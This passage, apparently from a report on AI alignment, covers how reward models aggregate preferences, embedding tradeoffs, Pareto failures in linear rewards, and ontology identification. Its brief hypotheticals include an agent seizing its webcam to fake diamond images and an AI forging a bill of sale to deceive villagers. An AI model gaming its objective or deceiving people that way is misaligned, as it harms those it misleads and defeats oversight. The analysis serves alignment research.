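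| Question-by-question majority | No: the remaining questions keep their majorities | Yes: asking about equal treatment costs Ben his garden | No, but the new answer can contradict the old ones | No: the same question gets the same answer twice |

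## How trained reward models represent the options

A reward model applies a voting rule that its developers rarely choose on purpose. In the simplest case, its scores rank the responses by Borda count.

### From comparisons to one score

After annotators compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a score *r*(*y*) to each response *y* by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, which assumes that people choose *y* over *z* with probability *F*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where *F*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of log 2, about 0.69, means odds of two to one. The developer then trains the language model to give higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior.

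The last step can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose people ask what color to paint their walls, and 60% of annotators prefer an answer that recommends white to one that recommends pink. The reward for white is then higher by log 1.5, about 0.41. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*βr*(*y*)), where *β* sets how strongly training favors responses with higher rewards. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, after training it recommends white 60% of the time when *β* is 1 and 98% of the time when *β* is 10.

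Pooled comparisons also carry little information about how much people care. Suppose paving Ben's garden raises the utility of each of two neighbors by 1 and lowers Ben's by 3.2. If all three choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, each neighbor favors paving 73% of the time and Ben favors it 4% of the time, for an average of 50%. The reward model therefore gives paving and not paving the same score, as it would if nobody cared, although paving lowers total welfare by 1.2. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises whenever the curve linking utilities to choices is not a straight line.

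The link with Borda holds exactly in the ideal case where the developer knows what share of people prefer each response to each other one, and can give every response any score. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from those in the comparisons. The best Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score because it makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score, and a response with a higher *r* has a higher predicted average. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

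A reward model fitted this way therefore scores responses that most people find acceptable higher than responses that some love and others hate. It also has the weakness that let two versions of a car park beat Ben's garden. If the developer first reduces each comparison to the majority's choice, as many do, the fit instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

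### Which responses count as different

Trained reward models compute a response's score from its embedding alone, so they can't score every response independently. Two responses with the same embedding get the same score, whatever the annotators think. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the embedding determines which responses count as different options, and that making it richer removes one kind of error but creates another.

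Their example has three responses described by two yes-or-no features. Two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Wins two to one against |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ | 1 | 0 | *y*₂ |
| *y*₂ | 0 | 1 | *y*₃ |
| *y*₃ | 1 | 1 | *y*₁ |

If the embedding contains only the first feature, the reward model can't distinguish *y*₁ from *y*₃, so it has to predict even odds between them, although two thirds of people prefer *y*₃. If the embedding contains both features, the model can give each response its own score, but no set of scores matches the preferences. Odds of two to one require the score of *y*₁ to exceed that of *y*₂ by log 2, *y*₂ to exceed *y*₃ by log 2, and *y*₃ to exceed *y*₁ by log 2. These requirements can't all be met, because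 score differences around a cycle must add up to zero and these add up to 3 log 2.

Dong and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. For each pair of responses, let *p* be the share of people who prefer the first. Let *q* be the average of *p* over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one, and let *f* be the reward model's prediction. The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts people's choices than a model that knew every *p*. It equals

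average of *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) + average of *D*(*q* ‖ *f*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the second probability predicts events that happen with the first. The first term, the *embedding loss*, measures the information that the embedding discards. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any set of scores.

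For the three responses, the best scores are equal under either embedding. If we draw both responses in each comparison at random, the losses are:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Adding the second feature moves the whole loss from one column to the other without reducing it. However, the poor fit with both features is evidence of a disagreement that a developer could investigate. If the model has only the first feature, every *q* is one half, and the disagreement looks like indifference.

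#### What a richer embedding changes

If a richer embedding keeps every distinction a poorer one made, its embedding loss is the same or lower, because *q* averages over fewer pairs and so stays closer to *p*. Its agreement cost tends to be higher, because it separates responses that may form cycles. An embedding that treats all responses alike has no cycles, since every *q* is one half. Three responses that form a clear cycle in the population still form one under an embedding unless it loses a lot of information.

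Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the agreement cost rises, and the cost itself can fall as the embedding becomes finer. If some set of scores fits every *p* perfectly, the full embedding has no agreement cost, but a coarser one may have some, because averages of Bradley–Terry probabilities may not fit any set of scores.

As predicted, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the embedding dimension increases in the experiments, and their total is often lowest at an intermediate dimension. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator have utilities that combine a ranking with a cyclic part that varies by type, and the embeddings are binary codes of increasing length. The real data are ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of kinds of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench), with embeddings from pretrained sentence encoders.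 The appendix's plots for MT-Bench and for a second encoder on the jokes and sushi also show the embedding loss falling and the agreement cost rising.

That last finding is not a reason to use a poorer embedding, because it does not show that people do better when the embedding hides their disagreements. If the final part of the network can turn an embedding into any scores, then with a richer embedding it can ignore the extra features and reproduce every set of scores that was possible before. With the best possible fit, the agreement cost therefore never rises by more than the embedding loss falls, so the total never goes up. If the total is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, the cause must be something else, such as fitting that stops short of the best scores. Some of the tests use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate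 reward model. In those tests the trained model stays fixed while the embedding changes, so nothing ensures that richer embeddings give a better fit. The formula is still a sound account of where the error comes from.

Developers usually train the embedding and the scores together, but this may not find a good balance. Dong and colleagues study a process in which each round shifts the responses toward those with higher scores. They prove that neither kind of error is guaranteed to shrink, and that the process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score. In a ten-round test on synthetic data, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others.

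### How a unanimous preference can lose

Two different texts rarely have exactly the same embedding when embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so near-mergers probably matter more than complete ones. If a score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, two responses with similar embeddings can get very different scores only if some weights are large, and those same weights are used to score every other response.

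Luise Ge and colleagues built a theory called linear social choice on this restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Each response is a point *y* in the embedding space, and each voter is a list of weights *v*. The voter prefers the response with the higher weighted sum, *v* · *y*. The fitted reward is also a list of weights, *θ*. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the Pareto principle, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear fit can violate the principle under Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar methods.

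Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single voter and three responses. The version here uses invented numbers, and its responses are advice to Ben about his garden. The first coordinate measures how detailed the advice is, and the second measures how much it considers his tenant Carla. The voter gives consideration for Carla twice the weight of detail, so *v* = (0.5, 1). The developer must choose a *θ* of length 1.

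| Response | Detail | Consideration for Carla | Voter's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The voter ranks the responses *a*, *c*, *b*. The best fit is about *θ* = (0.998, 0.055), which ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. The voter's own weights, scaled to length 1, would get all three comparisons right, but their loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the best fit. Response *a* is far from the other two in detail, so weighting detail heavily makes the two correct predictions involving *a* more confident. Responses *b* and *c* are close together, so getting their order wrong increases the loss only a little. The embedding includes consideration for Carla, which the voter cares about most, but the best fit gives it about an eighteenth of the weight it gives detail.

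Without the limit on the length of *θ*, the developer could multiply the voter's own weights by a large enough number to make all three predictions almost certain. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that several voters can create a similar limit by disagreeing. If some prefer *a* to *b* and others prefer *b* to *a*, a large gap between the two scores in either direction predicts some voters' preferences badly. Enough such disagreements keep the weights small, and common or long differences between responses then use up most of the available weight.

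#### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward more flexible than a weighted sum does not guarantee that it respects unanimity, because polynomials of any fixed degree can still fail. In their example, one voter has two thirds of the weight and cares only about the first coordinate, *x*, while the other cares only about the second, *y*. Among all but two of the responses, *x* rises only when *y* falls by more, so the voters disagree, and the best polynomial is close to −*x* − *y*. It matches the majority's preferences by using a low *y* as a proxy for a high *x*. Of the other two responses, one is slightly higher on both coordinates. Both voters prefer it, but the polynomial gives it the lower score. For polynomials of degree two, eight responses are enough to produce this failure.

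They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on parameter size, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers. Each proof fixes the model first and then finds responses that defeat it. A larger model could handle the same responses, so the theorems show that no fixed size is safe in every case, but not how often real reward models fail.

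The voters in these theorems can be people, but Hollender and Kraiczy mainly have in mind written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which developers use in methods like Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Principles fit the theory better than people do, because three principles all agree about a pair of responses far more often than thousands of annotators do. When they agree, the Pareto principle requires the response that is more helpful, honest and harmless to score higher. That is reasonable, but the principles can agree when the people affected do not. Carla's tenancy counts only if one of the principles covers it.

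### Changing the comparisons or allowing exceptions

Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards satisfy the Pareto principle across the whole embedding space if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. The theorem also requires at least two voters with different directions and a loss that meets mild conditions, as the Bradley–Terry loss does.

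The fitted *θ* cannot give lower scores in a direction that every voter likes. If it did, turning *θ* toward that direction without changing its length would align it better with every voter's weights. Because the comparisons are spread evenly, each voter's loss depends only on the length of *θ* and its angle to that voter's weights. Every voter's loss would therefore fall, so the original *θ* would not have been the best fit.

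Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths of the differences vary. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two voters in which the lengths trace an ellipse. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

Even this ideal data does not guarantee *majority consistency*, which requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a method that guarantees it, but the November 2026 text proves that the method can fail to do so. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If just over half the voters share one direction and the rest share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the larger group completely,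 and to switch entirely to the other group when a few voters change sides.

Whether data count as "uniform" also depends on the embedding's units. By symmetry, a Bradley–Terry fit to uniform data scales each voter's list of weights to length 1 and then adds the lists. Suppose Ann cares only about the first coordinate and Ben only about the second, so the two coordinates get equal weight. A change that gains 1 on Ann's coordinate and loses 2 on Ben's lowers the score. Now suppose a new embedding records Ann's coordinate in units a third as large, so that every value on it triples. Ann's and Ben's preferences stay the same. If the developer collects uniform data in the new units, the two coordinates again get equal weight, but the same change now gains 3 and loses 2, so it raises the score. Both rewards satisfy the Pareto principle, but whether the reward follows Ann's preference or Ben's on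 this change depends on the units. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding space has a natural standard for evenly spread data.

#### Exceptions for particular responses

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, treat the embedding and the comparisons as fixed. They first show that a linear reward can express only some rankings. If three responses lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, it can produce only two of the six possible rankings, because the scores must rise or fall steadily along the line. They then add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear score. They look for the smallest total slack that makes the corrected scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them.

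Each correction applies only to a single response that people have compared, so only the linear part can score new text. The version that works best therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong or only narrowly right. In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues reported results on data from an experiment with AI-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 groups.

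| Linear reward | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| New method | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, and the new method took about a quarter of the time. But the percentages cover the same comparisons that each method used for fitting. With 768 coordinates and 2,000 statements, a linear reward can easily overfit, so the results are little evidence of how it would rank new statements. The Bradley–Terry row does show that reversed unanimous preferences occur in practice, on real rankings with an ordinary sentence encoder.

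### Near-duplicate responses

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), which Halpern and colleagues summarize, proposes a remedy for the problem of near-copies. The paper defines a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two almost equal scores and barely changes the other scores. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense.

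Their remedy weights each response by the share of the embedding space that is closer to it than to any other response on the list. Two almost identical responses split the share that one of them would have had alone. The method weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights and adds a small penalty for extreme scores. The fit then ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the whole list, counting each opponent by its weight and itself as a tie.

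This can repair the vote on the car park, in which three of five villagers prefer the garden and all five prefer gravel to asphalt. Suppose the embedding is a line from 0 to 1 with the garden at 0 and asphalt at 1.

| Position of gravel | Weights (garden, gravel, asphalt) | Garden's score | Gravel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without weighting | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| 0.9, close to asphalt | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.555 | 0.480 |
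| 0.5, halfway | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.600 |

If the embedding puts gravel next to asphalt, the garden wins, as the majority wants. If it puts gravel halfway between asphalt and the garden, gravel wins again. The villagers' preferences and the weighting method are the same in both rows. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding and distance measure, so someone still has to decide when two responses are close.

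The guarantee also assumes that win rates change gradually across the embedding space. This seems safe for paraphrases, but less safe for two long letters to Carla that are identical except that one renews her lease and the other ends it. An embedding that reflects general style and topic might put them close together. The method would then treat them as near-copies and reduce the weight of both, even though no other difference in the list matters more to her.

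### Describing a model by its effects on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proposes describing an AI model by what it does for each person, whereas everything so far describes responses. Like linear social choice, it assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. A model's *impact vector* records, for each feature, how much more of it the model's choices deliver on average than coin tosses would. If *α* is the difference in features between two options and the model picks the first with probability *P*, the impact vector is the average of *α*(*P* − ½) over the choices the model will face. Each person's welfare is the dot product of their weights and the impact vector.

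Suppose the model repeatedly chooses between two planting plans for the village, and the first plan gives one more unit of shade and one less of sun. If the model picks the first plan 90% of the time, its impact is (0.4, −0.4). Ann values a unit of shade at 3 and cares about nothing else, so she gains 1.2. Ben values a unit of sun at 2, so he loses 0.8. The total is positive, so a planner who maximized it would always pick the first plan.

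Under this description, the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and each impact in its interior corresponds to exactly one setting of the relevant model parameters. A planner can therefore limit each person's loss, find the best impact within those limits, and then find a model that produces it. If Ben may lose at most 0.4, the model can pick the shady plan 70% of the time. A reward model doesn't allow this kind of control, because its single score doesn't show who gains and who loses.

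A limit on harm still doesn't protect Carla if the features leave out her vegetables. Measuring harm against a coin toss can also hide it. Suppose leaving Ann her kidney gives her 5 and taking it gives her −4, so a coin toss gives her 0.5 on average. Against that baseline, a model that always leaves the kidney gives her a gain of 4.5, one that always takes it gives her a loss of 4.5, and one that takes it half the time does her no harm. Measuring harm from what Ann has now would fix this case. But welfare is also averaged over all the model's choices, so enough shade from other choices could still offset the loss of her kidney.

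### Scores and rights

Ann needs to be decisive over what happens to her kidney, but none of the methods in this section makes a person decisive over any outcome. They rank responses or balance people's welfare without recording whose affairs a response concerns. When Ann asks what color to paint her own walls, the reward model ranks white above pink because 60% of the annotators prefer white. It does so even if she told it that she likes pink, provided the embedding lost that detail.

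Some developers try to solve this by fitting a separate reward to each user. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that do this with a handful of comparisons by treating each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared rewards. Ann would then probably get her pink walls. But a personal reward ranks every response by that user's preferences, including responses about other people's affairs. If Ben asks how to get a kidney, his reward may give the highest score to a plan that takes Ann's.

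## When the AI's model of the world differs from ours or changes

An AI can refuse Ben a plan that takes Ann's kidney only if it recognizes her kidney in its own model of the world. People state such protections in words like "kidney" and "consent", but the model an AI learns from data may contain nothing that matches these words, and a match may disappear when the AI improves its model. AI safety researchers call the task of finding what a goal refers to inside an AI's model *ontology identification*.

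### The diamond maximizer

The standard example, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example also assumes unlimited computing power, to rule out other obstacles. The programmers may still face either of two difficulties.

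*Unknown substrate* means that they don't know what the world is ultimately made of, and so don't know what diamonds are made of. They could define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but physicists might yet find something more basic than quarks. *Unknown representation* means that they know what diamonds are but can't find them in the AI's model.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could predict its sensory input, shows why representation is a problem. Its best program may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but its programmers only know how to read the output, such as a prediction of what the webcam will show. If they want diamonds, they could ask for pictures of diamonds, but the agent could produce those by taking control of the webcam. Trained networks raise a similar problem. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative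 Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) points out that two models can encode the same data while their internal variables stand for completely different concepts.

A version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms avoids this difficulty. If it labels each carbon atom with a 6 and lists the atoms bonded to it, the programmers can measure the amount of diamond by counting the sixes bonded to four other sixes. But the real world is not made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, the simplest explanation the agent can consider is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent would then ignore our universe and try to make diamonds in the one outside that computer.

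A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. According to Arbital, there is no known formula for this step, which it calls *utility rebinding*. Rebinding can also involve a value judgment. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts. Suppose an AI switches from a model of organs to a model of cells, and a laboratory has grown a third kidney from Ann's cells. A complete biological description of this kidney wouldn't settle whether anyone needs Ann's permission to give it to Ben.

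The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Arbital's article that the problem comes from the choice of example, because nobody would build a real AI by writing out a model of the world and marking the diamonds in it. He said the AI would learn what words refer to from its observations, and could use the same method again after physics changed. This seems right about new physics, since a language model that can discuss kidneys is unlikely to lose the concept when it reads about quarks. But the article also predicts that an AI will find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. A hospital's AI could similarly stop distinguishing donated kidneys from stolen ones because the difference doesn't help it predict recovery.

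*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of varying difficulty. Some concern the level of detail, as when a new theory breaks an old object into parts, and others concern physical or social context. Recognizing a kidney in a model of cells is mainly a problem of detail, while recognizing consent also depends on social context, because the same signature can mean different things depending on the pressure the signer was under.

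### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

For models small enough to write out, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a procedure for rebinding. Each model has a finite number of states. At every step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation. A translation *φ* gives each new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states *x*. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

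*U*′(*s*) = Σₓ *φ*(*x* | *s*) *U*(*x*).

To find *φ*, the procedure also uses a second translation, *ψ*, from the old model to the new one. It tests a pair of translations as follows:

1. Translate a new state into the old model with *φ*.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate that prediction back with *ψ*.
4. Measure how far it is from the new model's own prediction.

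It runs the same test in the other direction, compares the observations the two models predict, and looks for the *φ* and *ψ* with the smallest total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent starts with a model of a corridor that has four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a computer search was:

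| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third (middle) | Second (50.3%) or third (49.6%) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth |

The new right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, which is what most people would expect.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. The search found several local optima, so another run might produce a different translation. De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information, but translating the middle square into the old model and back gives the middle square only 28% of the time.

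The procedure's more serious limit for protecting people is that it judges a translation only by its predictions. If nothing the hospital's AI does or observes depends on whether Ann agreed to a transplant, a translation can confuse transplants with and without her consent without increasing the mismatch, however much the difference matters to her.

### Values that refer to our own model

De Blanc's agent starts with a known utility function over known states. With people, an AI has to learn both. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on *latent variables*, things people infer but don't observe directly. Ann wants her neighbors to be happy, not just to look happy to her, and she may care about people she will never meet.

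Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. She ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but she can't object to a massacre that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news.

Some of the things people value may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts will not be satisfied with a false belief that the ghosts are happy. An AI that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, it may find nothing in it that the wish refers to. Even an ordinary goal can fail in this way. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. This function works only if something in the agent's learned model fits the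 descriptions of John Smith and his health.

Ownership seems to fall somewhere between kidneys and ghosts, because Ben's deed and fence are physical objects but his title to the garden isn't. An AI could predict everything the villagers do about the garden by modeling who they *believe* owns it. If it protected that belief instead of the title, it could forge a bill of sale, convince everyone including Ben that he had sold the garden, and record no violation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the related point that an AI which pursues human values has to build its own goals on the concepts people use, and can't just track them as "quoted human concepts".

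### Concepts that are sure to translate

Some concepts might be so useful that every good model contains them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a condition under which one agent can rely on this. Two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy *mediation*: once the agent knows its value, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. An agent can then be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever variable the other uses, if and only if its own variable also satisfies *redundancy*. A variable is redundant if the agent can work out its value from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone.

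A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because any sizable chunk of the gas reveals it, and chunks far enough apart have almost nothing else in common.

The idea behind the proof is simple. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal the temperature, then the temperature is part of the information they share, and mediation requires the other agent's latent variable to include all the information they share. In the other direction, the other agent could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent variable, since each satisfies mediation trivially. So only something that can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone is sure to translate.

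The theorem allows small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two notes nearly always agree. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the note, compared with 1 bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

Natural latents don't always exist, and the ones that do may not be what Ann needs. Suppose *X*₁ is a scan of Ann and *X*₂ is a scan of Ben. Each scan shows whether her kidney was transplanted into him, and the scans have little else in common, so the transplant is roughly a natural latent. Neither scan shows whether she agreed, so the theorem guarantees nothing about consent. Consent might be a natural latent over different evidence, such as the donor form and a nurse's memory, but someone has to choose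 evidence that reveals it. A comment on *Natural Latents* similarly notes that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

Ownership satisfies redundancy when the land registry, the fence and the neighbors' habits all point to the same owner. If the registry lists the land as common but Ben has enclosed it, the registry and the fence point to different owners. The guarantee therefore fails in disputes, when people most need their claims respected.

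*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely dealing with fuzzy concepts such as loyalty. One commenter doubts that even honesty would make sense to a superintelligent AI. People don't call an ant trap dishonest, because they don't regard ants as partners in communication, and such an AI might regard people the same way. Consent could have the same weakness if it applies only between beings who ask one another's permission.

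### Evidence from trained networks

Trained networks share many human concepts of physical objects, but the match isn't complete. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who analyzed 4.7 million judgments by people and two AI models about which object in a group was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects. For people and for each model, the researchers derived 66 dimensions that could explain the choices, such as whether an object is related to animals. The models' dimensions aligned closely with the human ones. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's representations to predict people's odd-one-out choices, but their accuracy stayed below 67.67%, the ceiling the researchers estimated from how well people agree with one another.

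The evidence on abstract concepts is less reassuring. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated three psychology experiments on 21 language models. In one, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. A language model sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and word associations. The researchers then correlated each category's frequency across the nouns with the human answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

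| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 235 other abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion and morality | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The models gave too many word associations and too few emotions and internal states, and their answers were more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did better at rating but not reliably better at listing. Using a language model to sort the answers doesn't explain the gap, since sorting a sample by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

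A model that lists few emotions for "loss" may still represent losing a home as painful, and the ratings suggest that it largely does. But an AI that writes its own description of outcomes is doing something closer to listing than to rating. If asked what changes when Ben loses his garden, it might mention the deed and the land but leave out his grief. If so, it would help if someone thought to ask it directly about people's feelings.

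Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two small models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. For most dimensions, they found a feature that correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. This is some progress on unknown representation, but some of the features also responded to words outside their dimension, and both models came from the same family.

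Agreement between networks doesn't settle the matter either. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" holds that more capable models converge on a common representation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores for inflation caused by model size and by selecting the best-matching layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbors, but the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the correction method itself could have removed this trend, so overall convergence remains uncertain. Agreement about neighbors would not be enough for Ann, because two models can agree that donating a kidney and losing one by force are close neighbors.

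Accurate prediction is also weak evidence of shared structure. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared language models with patterns of brain activity that speakers and listeners share. It found significant but incomplete convergence and warns that a model can predict brain activity well while organizing and weighting meanings differently from people.

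### Combining utilities before or after translation

When a goal combines several people's utilities, someone has to decide whether to combine them before or after translating them into the new model. The example and proofs in this part are original to this report.

Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor is a robot with a lamp. In its old model, the corridor has four squares, with Ann's door at the second and Ben's at the third. Ann and Ben each get 1 if the robot stands at their own door and 0 if it stands at the other's. The village decides by maximin, and could instead install a ceiling light worth 0.4 to each of them. The robot then learns that the corridor has five squares, and that the new middle square corresponds half to the old second square and half to the old third.

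| Order | Calculation for the middle square | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then translate | ½ × min(1, 0) + ½ × min(0, 1) | 0 | Ceiling light, with 0.4 |
| Translate, then combine | min(½ × 1 + ½ × 0, ½ × 0 + ½ × 1) | 0.5 | Middle square |

Under maximin, translating first never gives a new state a lower score than combining first. In each old state, everyone has at least the lowest utility in that state, so everyone's average over the old states is at least the average of those lowest utilities. Translating first can give a new state a high score even if every old state it resembles leaves someone with nothing.

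For a fixed weighted sum, the order makes no difference. Let *w*ᵢ be person *i*'s weight and *u*ᵢ(*x*) their utility in the old state *x*. Then

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ [Σₓ *φ*(*x* | *s*) *u*ᵢ(*x*)] = Σₓ *φ*(*x* | *s*) [Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*)].

The left side translates first and the right side combines first, but both add up the same products, *w*ᵢ *φ*(*x* | *s*) *u*ᵢ(*x*), one for each person and each old state, so the two sides are equal.

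The proof requires the weights to stay the same, which rules out the rescaled sum, because translation can change a person's best and worst outcomes. It also requires one translation for everyone. Suppose Ann thinks the middle square is 90% like the old second square, and Ben thinks it is 90% like the old third. Translating each person's utilities by their own view gives 0.9 each, for a total of 1.8. If the village adds the utilities before translating, the total is 1 in both old states, so the middle square scores 1 under any mixture of them. A brighter ceiling light worth 0.6 to each, or 1.2 in total, therefore loses to the middle square if the village translates first and beats it if the village adds first. As with the duel, the total of 1.8 comes from incompatible beliefs.

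Economists have studied a closely related problem. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish *ex ante* judgments, made before uncertainty is resolved, from *ex post* judgments, made afterwards. Myerson (1981) proves in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that a method of social choice that satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition must be utilitarian. Prettenthaler explains that linearity can be understood as requiring *ex ante* and *ex post* evaluation to be equivalent.

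But the "half" in a translation need not be a chance that will later be resolved. The middle square will never turn out to be the old second square, because the corridor never had four squares. Whether 0 or 0.5 is the better score depends on how far the lamp shines. If Ann's and Ben's doors are at the new second and fourth squares and the lamp lights only one square, a robot in the middle helps neither. If the light reaches both doors, 0.5 may be about right. De Blanc's procedure treats both cases the same, because it uses no information about doors or lamps.

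A rule that produces only a ranking has no number to translate. If the village ranks the old second square first, the ceiling light next and the old third square last, that ranking doesn't determine where the middle square belongs. An AI that keeps only a collective score, as a reward model does, has already combined people's preferences, so when its model of the world changes, it can't go back and work out what the new states mean for Ann.

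### What can happen to an interest

Translation can preserve an interest. Suppose an AI replaces its model of organs with a model of cells, and every arrangement of cells clearly matches one kind of old state, in which Ann has both kidneys, has donated one, or has lost one by force. Each new state then takes its utility from that one kind of old state. Losing a kidney by force is still worth −4 to Ann, so she has the same protection as before.

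Translation can also erase an interest by averaging. Suppose the new model describes transplants only by tissue condition and recovery speed, and the translation treats "successful transplant" as 95% donation and 5% taking. Ann's average utility of 5.5 then counts in favor of a transplant even if she refuses one, as it did with the hospital's merged records, but here nobody chose to merge anything. An auditor reading the original goal would find the two kinds of transplant listed separately, each with the right utility.

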